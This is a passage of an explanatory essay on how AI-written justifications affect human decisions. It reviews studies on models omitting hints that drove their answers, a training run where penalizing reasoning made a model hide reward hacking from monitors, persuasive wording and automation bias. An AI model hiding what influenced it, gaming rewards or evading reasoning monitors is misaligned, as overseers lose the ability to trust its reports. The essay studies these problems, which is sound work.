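| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| An illicitly obtained answer key gives this answer | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of cases on average, with individual models ranging from 40 to 90 percent. A model's size had little to do with how often it acknowledged the hint. A board member might easily include something like the two least acknowledged hints without meaning to influence the answer. She might mention what a consultant thinks, or return to a conversation in which the chatbot has already made a recommendation.

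The percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent in this study and 39 percent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a looser standard for acknowledging a hint. Within Young's study, a second method that first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" put acknowledgment of the professor hint at 97 percent instead of 54. A model can mention the professor's opinion and then credit its answer to its own analysis, so a reader may learn that the hint was there but not that it decided the answer. Even by the more generous method, models failed to acknowledge hints in about one case in six.

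These figures are for the full reasoning, but a board or an applicant may see only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55 percent of cases, in both in 32 percent, in neither in 12 percent, and only in the answer in 0.5 percent. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in its reasoning in 93 percent of its 819 cases but never in its answer. Qwen3.5-27B referred to it in the reasoning but not the answer in only 20 percent of cases.

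This comparison is rough because it relies on keywords such as "expert" and "leaked", and because an answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it. The omissions need not be deliberate. Young hypothesizes that they result from training that rewards correct answers, which may teach a model to leave out a reference that would look suspicious. Whatever the cause, a person who reads only the answer will usually not see that a hint influenced it.

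### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

If a model's reasoning shows it taking improper shortcuts, a developer might be tempted to penalize it for writing about them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this happened by accident, because a penalty for shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a program might pass its tests by recognizing them rather than solving the problem.

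Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that language about hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The model failed to mention 11.2 percent of its hacks at the start of training and 36.4 percent by the end. If the number of hacks rose as much as the signs of them, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that hacking was declining.

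The penalty probably caused the model to mention its hacks less often. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The affected run was small and not part of any released model, and the model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning.

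The reasons in a final answer don't have this protection, since human raters read and score them. A rater would probably score an answer that deferred to the finance director lower than one that discussed emergencies, even if the director's preference drove both. Google's experiment didn't test this, but the pressure is similar.

Training can also make models' explanations more faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a method that teaches models to state what influenced them, which reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88 to 6 percent. They also cite a method that trains a model to keep its answers consistent when one kind of misleading cue is present. The effect carried over to eight kinds of cue that weren't included in the training.

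### Advocacy through wording

The wording of a justification can steer its reader even when the reasons are true and faithful. The chatbot could write that 98 out of 100 women would reach the larger hospital before giving birth, or that two out of 100 would give birth on the way. Both statements report the same fact, but the second may make a board member more reluctant to close the unit. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

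Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, a different group from the one that studied sycophancy, use the term rhetorical misalignment for wording that leads people to decide worse than they could have with the same information. They measure it as a loss:

loss = R* − R

R* is the average payoff a perfectly rational reader would get after reading the model's text, and R is the average payoff real readers get. If the payoff is being right, and rational readers would be right 80 percent of the time while real readers are right 74 percent of the time, the loss is six percentage points.

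Their experiment with people used 363 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 162 participants who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered each question alone, read an analysis written by one of eight models, and could then change their answer. Averaged across the eight models, participants changed 27.58 percent of their answers. Of all answers, 2.81 percent changed from right to wrong, about 17 percent changed from wrong to right, and the rest of the changes were from one wrong answer to another.

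Reading the analyses helped far more often than it hurt, and overall accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent. Harmful changes, from a right answer to a wrong one, averaged 2.81 percent of all answers and ranged from none with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6 percent with a small model based on Llama. The average is low partly because more than half of the first answers were already wrong. Of the answers that had been right, roughly 6 percent were changed to wrong ones.

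This experiment can't show how much of the change was due to wording. The analyses also contained medical facts and arguments that participants may not have considered, and the models' answers were wrong in 35 percent of cases. No group read the same content in neutral language, and none reconsidered the question without reading an analysis, which might also have changed some answers.

The participants' comments don't show whether the AI's wording persuaded them, either. One participant gave up a correct answer after reading that earwax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss in a patient who reported hearing well. Cheng, Chan and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion, the tendency to give possible losses more weight than equal gains. But the sentence also raised a medical possibility, so its content may have mattered as much as its wording. The most common pattern, in 59 percent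 of the comments they classified, was deference to the AI as an expert source, and people might defer to it however it phrased its advice.

Some harmful changes are hard to attribute to bad advice. Participants who were right at first switched to a wrong answer 10.3 percent of the time when the model was wrong, and 5.6 percent of the time when the model was also right. In the latter cases, something in the model's analyses, or in how people read them, led participants away from an answer that matched the model's.

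The researchers held the evidence constant only in a second test, which used simulated readers. They broke one analysis of each question into separate claims, rewrote the claims in neutral language and had every model write from the same set. They then used DeepSeek-V3.1 to simulate two readers, one following Bayesian principles and the other prone to common human biases. The two readers chose different answers in 14.6 percent of cases when the text came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, but in only 1.1 percent when it came from GPT-5.1. The two readers did not differ significantly in accuracy when they read text from the larger models.

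Even this test may not fully isolate the effect of wording. The simulated rational reader was right 92 percent of the time with GPT-5.1's texts and 80 percent with the small model's. A rational reader should do about equally well with texts that convey the same claims equally well, so the small model may have dropped or garbled some claims. When the models could choose their own content, the two readers disagreed on 9.9 percent of GPT-5.1's texts, up from 1.1 percent. With a capable model, the choice of what to include may therefore matter more than the phrasing. A board member would probably learn more by looking for missing facts than by removing loaded words.

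### What a reviewer can infer

The chatbot's page can help the board member judge whether its recommendation is defensible. If she checks the reasons and finds them sound, even given the two vacant posts, the board could justify keeping the unit open, whatever caused the chatbot to recommend it. If not, she has grounds to reject the advice. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that stated reasoning is more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones, since a model can leave out something that influenced its answer without making a visible mistake.

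She can learn much less from the page about why the chatbot recommended keeping the unit. Suppose she pasted in a memo from the finance department and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it influenced the recommendation. The chatbot's answer doesn't mention the memo. In Young's comparison of reasoning and answers, 67 percent of the answers that followed a hint didn't mention it. If that rate applied here, and the chatbot would never mention the memo unless it had influenced the answer, the omission should lower her estimate only from 50 percent to 40.

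Reading the full reasoning would help more. Only about 12 percent of the reasoning in those cases failed to mention the hint, so on the same assumptions, her estimate would fall to 11 percent if the reasoning didn't mention the memo. The actual drop would be smaller, because a model that isn't influenced by a memo may still discuss it before rejecting it. The figures come from exam questions with blatant hints, and subtler influences may be easier to leave out.

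Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to recommend which claims to refuse, and each refusal letter gives a lawful reason. The recommendations could still depend on something the letters leave out, such as the applicant's district, and a reviewer who read them one at a time might approve every one. Arcuschin and colleagues found the models' leaning towards yes or no only by comparing answers across many questions.

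The board member can make a similar, smaller comparison by repeating the test she used for her own leaning, this time with and without the memo. She should ask the model several times each way, because its answers vary by chance.

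## What generated reasons do to the person deciding

The board member can use those comparisons to learn something about what influenced the chatbot's recommendation. How its reasons affect her is a separate question. They may help her decide well about the maternity unit, or only make her more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot recommends.

Reliance is how often people follow a model's recommendations, and over-reliance is following them when they are wrong. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Persuasion experiments usually can't show how much a model's reasons add to reliance or over-reliance, because they compare people who got a recommendation and reasons with people who got neither. Some people follow advice simply because it was given, so the recommendation alone could account for some of the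 difference. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers have to give everyone the same recommendation and show the reasons to only some of them.

### Moral advice with the argument removed

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early experiment on chatbot advice. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others, although the questions differed only in wording.

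The researchers then showed each person one of six of these answers and asked them to judge a case in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, somebody can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, somebody can stop it by pushing a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of using the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

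Most people agreed with whichever advice they read. Of those who read ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice, 63 percent said it was right to push the stranger, compared with 25 percent of those who read its argument against. When the researchers attributed the same answers to "a moral advisor", the figures were 72 and 17 percent. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot therefore did little, if anything, to reduce its influence.

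People also misjudged how the advice affected them. In the preprint *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, 80 percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice, while only 67 percent said this of the other participants. Yet the judgments they believed they would have made without advice differed depending on which advice they had read. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have held similar views without it, and many participants must have been wrong about how they would have judged.

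The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how much either answer influenced people. The researchers also excluded 59 percent of their recruits, who could not say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The advice probably influenced these inattentive readers less.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), a follow-up with 1,269 people, tested whether the arguments mattered. Each person read one of two ChatGPT answers, one for the sacrifice and the other against it. Some read the whole answer, and others read it without the sentences that argued for the recommendation. The table gives the share who then said it was right to push the stranger.

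| Advice | With the argument | Recommendation only |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for the sacrifice | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, against it | 27% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", for the sacrifice | 75% | 78% |
| "Moral advisor", against it | 18% | 19% |

Chance could explain every difference between the two columns. A recommendation from ChatGPT without an argument separated the two groups by 54 points, and adding the argument had no measurable further effect. People did find the advice more plausible with the argument, rating it 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.29 without it.

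Krügel and his co-authors think that a moral dilemma is a burden and that people accept any advice that relieves them of it. An earlier paper, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), fits this idea. In two studies with 1,925 people, Ikeda found that those with a stronger fear of being wrong were easier to influence, and that this had nothing to do with how much they trusted AI. But the advice did not always work. People ignored it, for example, when it recommended taking a small reward at once.

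The follow-up also suggests that people find the advice plausible because they have followed it and are rationalizing their choice. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the identical text as more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral advisor. The ChatGPT group may have credited the argument because they had no authority to point to. This evidence is weak because it comes only from people who followed the advice. Across all participants, the difference was only about 0.2 points.

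A simpler explanation for why the argument added so little is that it contained nothing new. Anyone who reads the dilemma can see that five lives are more than one and that pushing a stranger to his death is terrible. If arguments persuade mainly through the facts they supply, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, a few sentences on a familiar dilemma should have little effect, while a page on the maternity unit that cites driving times and staffing costs could have more.

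### Explanations for a prediction

The trolley problem has no known correct answer, so these experiments show that people agreed with the advice but not whether they judged well. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) used questions with known answers. Their 320 participants looked at a table of facts about a person and judged whether that person earned more than a certain income, or whether a student had passed a course. Each participant made 20 judgments and learned after each one whether it was right.

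Every participant saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70 percent of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction. The others also read GPT-4o's explanation of it, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, depending on the group. The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy.

The four groups differed in how much they relied on the predictions, but not detectably in accuracy. In pairwise comparisons, people who read neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. Persuasive explanations seemed to have a similar effect, but the result was only marginally significant. Reliance tapered off with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because readers did not believe them. A reader who watches for loaded language could therefore miss the neutral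 explanations, which had the clearest effect.

A further analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance, helps explain why more reliance did not bring more accuracy. People who saw only the prediction showed some judgment about it, following right predictions more often than wrong ones. With explanations, they followed wrong predictions more often too, and by at least as much as right ones. The effect on accuracy depends on both changes:

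accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

Here *a* is the share of predictions that are right, *R* is how often people follow the right ones, and *W* is how often they follow the wrong ones. With only two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong prediction gets the right answer. The table uses invented values for *R* and *W* and sets *a* at 70 percent.

| | Follows right predictions | Follows wrong predictions | Correct decisions |
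|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 80% | 60% | 68% |
| Explanation raises both equally | 85% | 65% | 70% |
| Explanation raises over-reliance more | 85% | 72% | 68% |

If explanations raise both rates equally, people become slightly more accurate because they more often follow a model that is usually right. An experiment of this size would probably not detect a gain of two points, so the finding that accuracy did not change is compatible with a small benefit or a small loss. It does rule out the large improvement that some might expect from explanations.

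The other measures showed no benefit either. Explanations did not bring people's confidence closer to their accuracy. About 30 percent of participants who saw a bare prediction or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the model, compared with 23 percent of those who read persuasive explanations, though this difference could have been due to chance. People also took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations.

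The explanations had little chance to be useful in this task, because GPT-4o worked from the same kind of facts that participants had. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Marusich and colleagues had newer models write explanations for the same cases, and based on the text they don't expect very different results, but they did not test these explanations on people. Their findings agree with a meta-analysis they cite, which found that older explanation methods, such as lists of the factors behind a prediction, often failed to improve decisions beyond what the prediction alone achieved.

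Telling people how sure the model is might help them more than an explanation, but the evidence for this is weak. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues. People caught 16.2 percent of the model's mistakes when it explained its answer, and 37.5 percent when it gave a probability that the answer was right. The researchers first titled their paper *The Persuasion Paradox*. In August 2026 they issued a revision without the word "persuasion". In it, the differences between the four kinds of support they tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055), and they concluded that no single kind works for every task.

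Explanations designed to mislead may be more dangerous than those in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, where GPT-4o wrote justifications for its own predictions. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues, in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

### Rationales for rejecting an idea

Organizations often want AI to help people with a messier job, sorting through applications. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment on this with MIT Solve, which funds social ventures through annual competitions. In the experiment, 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 real entries to a health equity competition should go on to the next round. They worked without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail each entry, or with the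 same recommendation and a written rationale.

Screeners who saw a recommendation from GPT-4, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those who worked without AI. Adding the rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry, or failing it on an objective criterion, one that depends on measurable facts. But when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, where screeners had no fact to check its reasons against, they followed it 12 points more often if they had read a rationale. Experts responded the same way as everyone else.

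More agreement with GPT-4 would be good if its recommendations were better than the screeners' own judgment. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports on the quality of 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners made better decisions with AI than without it, but those who read rationales did no better than those who saw only the recommendation. The researchers also found some evidence that the rationales led people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

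The newest version reports less favorable results for the rationales. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the researchers compared the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel and found that recommendations alone improved the screeners' decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales made screeners especially likely to follow wrong advice to reject, so they turned down more entries that the panel would have advanced.

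The 2025 and 2026 accounts differ on whether people who read rationales did better than people with no AI. In both, adding rationales made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendation but did not lead to better decisions than the recommendation alone. The panel's verdicts are only a benchmark, because nobody knows which of the 48 ideas would have succeeded.

The researchers attribute the harm to what is effectively automation bias, though they don't use the term. Wright reports that they think screeners relied on persuasive text instead of checking independently, and so overruled the AI less often when it was wrong. Records of mouse movements from the first version give this some support. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to examine. But the extra clicking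 may not have caused the disagreement, since screeners who already disagreed might have been looking for grounds to say so.

These screeners had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because someone who wrongly rejects an entry seldom hears about it again. The same is true of an official who wrongly refuses a grant.

### An adviser that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how much such feedback matters. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser, GPT-4.5. The researchers had told GPT-4.5 to argue for a particular answer each time, and they warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

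In the first four rounds, GPT-4.5 always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the last round, it argued against each participant's own answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after every round and others never did. The table shows how many switched to GPT-4.5's answer in the last round.

| Last round | Feedback, adviser always right before | Feedback, adviser always wrong before | No feedback, adviser always right before | No feedback, adviser always wrong before |
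|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, participant unsure | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| Conversation, participant sure and correct | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, participant sure and correct | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people relied much less on an adviser that had misled them. Without feedback, there was no sign that people trusted an adviser less after four wrong answers in a row. The always-wrong adviser's 10-point lead in the middle row could be due to chance. Even with feedback, 61 percent of unsure participants followed an adviser that had been wrong every time. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of them would have switched by chance, because they had hardly any confidence in their first answer.

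People trusted the adviser from the first round and stopped only when feedback gave them a reason to. Some people who got no feedback seem to have been suspicious. In a survey after one experiment, participants rated how often the adviser had been wrong. They gave the always-wrong adviser 4.0 out of 7 and the always-right one 3.0, although they had followed both equally often.

The bottom row shows participants who got no reasons, only a message stating which answer was correct. Overall, 42 percent of people who were sure of a correct answer gave it up after a conversation, compared with 17 percent after a one-line hint. Reasons made a large difference here, unlike in the trolley experiments. GPT-4.5 could answer objections and offer arguments about physics or probability that the participant had never considered. People who are sure of an answer also need some reason to give it up, whereas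 people torn over a dilemma may welcome any advice, even without reasons.

### When reasons help

Advice from a model often makes people more accurate. In the experiment by Cheng, Chan and colleagues, the readers with medical training got more answers right after reading a model's analysis, and Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer. Marusich and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which a model's help raised accuracy by 10 percent on logic questions from the US law school admission test. These studies all compare advice with no advice. A model that is right more often than its readers would improve their answers even without giving reasons, so these gains don't conflict with the finding that reasons added nothing to a bare recommendation.

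The experiments by Jones and colleagues give better evidence that reasons themselves can help. The first four rounds used questions that participants had been very sure about, rightly or wrongly. The table shows how often participants without feedback changed their answers in those rounds when the adviser disagreed.

| | Adviser argues for the right answer | Adviser argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
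| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| One-line hint | 25% | 32% |

Conversation made both correct and incorrect advice more persuasive, but the effect was far larger for correct advice. The likelihood ratio for the conversations is 81/48, or about 1.7, close to the 1.9 estimated earlier from Claude's performance in a quiz. With hints, people were no more likely to accept the adviser's answer when the adviser was right than when the adviser was wrong.

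Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the true and false arguments went to different groups of people, so the result needs repeating. It is also limited, because the adviser was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong on questions participants were unsure about. In the experiment with feedback, it persuaded 76 percent of unsure people when it was right and 82 percent when it was wrong, a difference that chance could explain.

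A plausible reading is that reasons help a reader reach the truth only when she has something to check them against. A person who is sure of a physics answer usually has some idea why and can compare it with the adviser's argument. A sound argument may show her where she went wrong, and a false one is more likely to conflict with something she knows. A person who is guessing can only judge whether the argument sounds right.

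The last experiment by Jones and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a reader can gain. Members of the public discussed questions with GPT-5 or another participant, and got feedback each time. In the last round, the adviser again argued against each person's answer, and was right about half the time. Accuracy rose from 50 to 61 percent during that round. It would have stayed at 50 percent if the adviser had been equally persuasive when right and when wrong.

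GPT-5 persuaded 78 percent of people when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong. Human advisers persuaded 65 percent when they were right and 33 percent when they were wrong. If each was right half the time, these rates imply that people would be correct about 58 percent of the time after talking to GPT-5 and 66 percent after talking to a person. The human advisers therefore appear to have been more useful despite being less persuasive, although the experiment was too small to establish that being right affected their persuasiveness more than GPT-5's.

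This may be partly because people argue badly for things they don't believe. All the human advisers had answered the questions themselves before the researchers gave them a side to argue. When they had to defend a wrong answer after choosing the right one, they succeeded only 26 percent of the time. Listeners can benefit from this half-heartedness, but they don't get it from a model that argues equally well for anything.

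Reasons can also help a reader who knows something that the model doesn't. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions about which borrowers would default. In one experiment, explanations of the predictions made the lenders' decisions more accurate when combined with information that only the lenders had, but the lenders undervalued the explanations.

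If a chatbot advises a hospital board member to close a unit and gives two vacant posts as its main reason, she can discount the advice because she knows that the hospital stopped advertising those posts last spring. She couldn't do this if the chatbot gave only a recommendation. But discounting the advice works only if the recommendation depended on the vacancies. If the chatbot would have recommended closing the unit anyway, she will discount the advice too much.

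Chan also found that explanations can let people apply their own values. When an explanation showed that the AI penalized women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have made the most profit. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan considers this consistent with willful ignorance. The chair of the hospital board, who wants the rooms for surgery, might likewise prefer a recommendation to close that doesn't include too much detail about the women who have no car.

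Professional expertise did not reliably protect people from being persuaded. The experts at MIT Solve were as responsive to written rationales as the other screeners, and readers with medical training gave up some of their right answers when the model was wrong. Knowledge of the particular question seems to matter more than a professional background. In the last round of the conversations that Jones and colleagues arranged, the adviser persuaded 84 percent of people who were unsure and 42 percent of those who were sure and correct. People who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, resisted best. Flattery was the tactic that most often accompanied successful persuasion.

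Feedback helps most when people can easily tell from it how reliable the adviser is. Participants in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues learned the right answer after every judgment, yet explanations still made them follow wrong predictions more often. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so its record was still mixed after 20 judgments, and participants couldn't determine from a table of facts whether a student would pass. An adviser that is always right or always wrong is much easier to judge after four rounds.

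The board will get very little feedback. If it closes the unit, it will learn about roadside births and about outcomes at the larger hospital, but not what would have happened if the unit had stayed open. A bad year could follow a good decision, and with only 310 births a year, serious emergencies may be too rare to show within several years whether the chatbot's advice was right.

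## What it takes for a person to be the one who decides

The board will learn too little from later events to tell whether it decided well, but it can still examine how its members reached the decision and whether they were really the ones who made it. A hospital that lets a chatbot write its board papers will probably say that people remain in charge. The usual argument is that the decision is a person's own because that person has read the reasons and makes the final choice.

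Governments rely on similar assurances. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for instance, uses an algorithm to help child welfare staff choose which cases to investigate, and stresses that the algorithm doesn't dictate their decisions.

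### Three votes on one memo

Suppose the chair of the hospital board, who wants the rooms for surgery, decided months ago that the maternity unit should close. The chair asks a chatbot to argue for closing it, to use as a pretext, and sends the result to the board as a memo without mentioning the request. A shopkeeper who recently joined the board reads the memo the night before the meeting, finds it convincing and votes to close the unit.

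A retired nurse wrote down her criteria before she opened the memo. She would vote to close only if an ambulance could reach the larger unit within 70 minutes on a January night, and if that unit had room for 310 more births a year. She reads the memo for errors and notices its driving time comes from a summer month. She gets the winter figures from the ambulance service, confirms the larger unit has room, and votes to close as well.

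All three read the reasons and made a final choice, so the assurance applies equally to each. The table shows how they would have voted in other circumstances.

| | If the memo had argued for keeping the unit | If the January drive took two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | Keep it | Close it, unless the memo mentioned the drive |
| Chair | Close it | Close it |
| Nurse | Close it | Keep it |

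The shopkeeper's vote depended on which side the chair asked the chatbot to argue, so the chair had more control over it than the shopkeeper did. The chair's vote was the chair's decision, but the reasons in the memo did not affect it. Only the nurse's vote depended on the facts about the unit.

This may be unfair to the shopkeeper, since people often defer to doctors and lawyers, and choosing whom to trust is also a decision. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ask whether deference leaves people with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or acting against their own values. They don't treat it as harmful in itself. The shopkeeper could sensibly have deferred to an adviser who had weighed both sides and had a good record. But he didn't know that the memo was written to be one-sided on request, so he never chose to trust an advocate.

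The chair could truthfully say that the chatbot made no difference to the vote. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a similar defence in *State v. Loomis*. It allowed judges to consult a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided they used their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the estimate. Green finds this contradictory, because a tool can improve decisions only if it changes some of them. The memo did improve the nurse's decision, because its mistake sent her to the ambulance service.

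### The conditions of a real decision

The nurse had formed a view independently, had access to the evidence behind the argument, and had the time and power to refuse. If she is also accountable for her vote, she meets the main conditions for a decision to be her own, though each is harder to meet than it sounds.

People who see a recommendation before forming a view tend to stay close to it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. An algorithm can also change what people think a decision is about. Green cites experiments with simulated court cases in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk score. Similarly, a memo that spends most of a page on rare emergencies could lead a board member to give them more weight, even if the member rejects its conclusion.

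In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend that people record their own view before they see the machine's. This guards against anchoring and leaves a record for others to examine. It isn't enough by itself, because the chair also had a view before the memo existed. The nurse's note was more useful because she wrote down what evidence would change her vote.

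Reading a model's reasons doesn't give a person access to the evidence. This kind of gap mattered in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes in detail. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level around the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. The operators had the final say and had checked their instruments, but the readings gave them a false picture of the water level.

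A board member who has only the memo is in a similar position. She needs the briefing papers and the ambulance records, and preferably a conversation with someone who works in the unit. More explanation from the machine may only make her more likely to agree. Green cites a study in which even explanations with no basis in how the algorithm worked increased people's trust in it.

A person can also have the power to refuse without being able to use it. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Elish says the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover. But two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and neither of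 the pilots at the controls could feel what the other was doing. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the warning started again.

Office procedures can discourage the right action too. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval before an official may override an algorithm. Green lists this requirement among the practices that researchers should evaluate. It might prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing easier than overriding if officials can accept a recommendation without explanation. The shopkeeper was formally free to vote against closure, but he had one evening to find a reason.

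### Answerability without control

Answerability gives a person a reason to take care and gives the public someone to question. But if the person lacks control, it only determines who gets the blame. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

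In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The driver may have been looking down and did not brake in time. Elish objects to explaining accidents by operators' mistakes alone, though she does not deny that operators make them.

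Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the companies behind the system all blamed the investigators. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

The operator doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the manufacturer. The operators had no way of knowing about the fault, and a months-long inquiry had traced it to the software before the accidents became widely known. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicized accidents in which the operator seemed able to act. Her evidence is a handful of accidents and their press coverage, so it can't show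 how common the pattern is.

If someone died on the way to the larger unit, the death would be sudden and public, and the shopkeeper's vote would be on record. He should answer for signing something he hadn't checked, but the chair should answer for ordering a one-sided memo and hiding the request. Whoever decided that a chatbot could write board papers without disclosing its instructions shares the responsibility. If investigators looked only at the final votes, they would treat the three members alike.

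### How oversight wears people down

Someone who meets all these conditions at first may gradually stop meeting them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", especially with AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. The user has to approve step after step, and after enough requests stops reading them closely. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work and becomes worse at recognizing mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill in 1983 as an irony of automation, since operators become less prepared to take over from a failing machine as it does more of their work.

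Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could affect how models are trained. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in training. A tired reviewer tends to approve whatever reads smoothly, so training could reward confident summaries that leave out complications. Those summaries would make the next reviewer less likely to look closely. If models were trained this way on written justifications, they would become increasingly good at getting people to approve them.

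The loop is still a hypothesis. The paper argues for a position and draws on earlier research, including studies of older kinds of automation and programmers' accounts of their own work, but it doesn't measure how anyone's judgement changes over several years. It also answers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions while it is still working.

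One vote on a maternity unit is unlikely to tire anyone, so the argument applies better to an official who approves dozens of refusal letters a day. But if a chatbot writes the hospital's board papers for five years, the staff who once compiled the figures may leave, and there may be nobody left who can recognize a summer driving time in a memo. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people regularly do the work without AI. They also say that nobody who benefits from an output's approval should review it, which would keep the chair from vouching for the memo.

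### Judging the arguments or choosing the values

People who agree that humans should stay involved in decisions disagree about what the humans should do. One view is that the model should argue and the human should judge, as a jury does after listening to lawyers. A juror doesn't need to know as much as the lawyers to judge their arguments, and a board member doesn't need to be an obstetrician.

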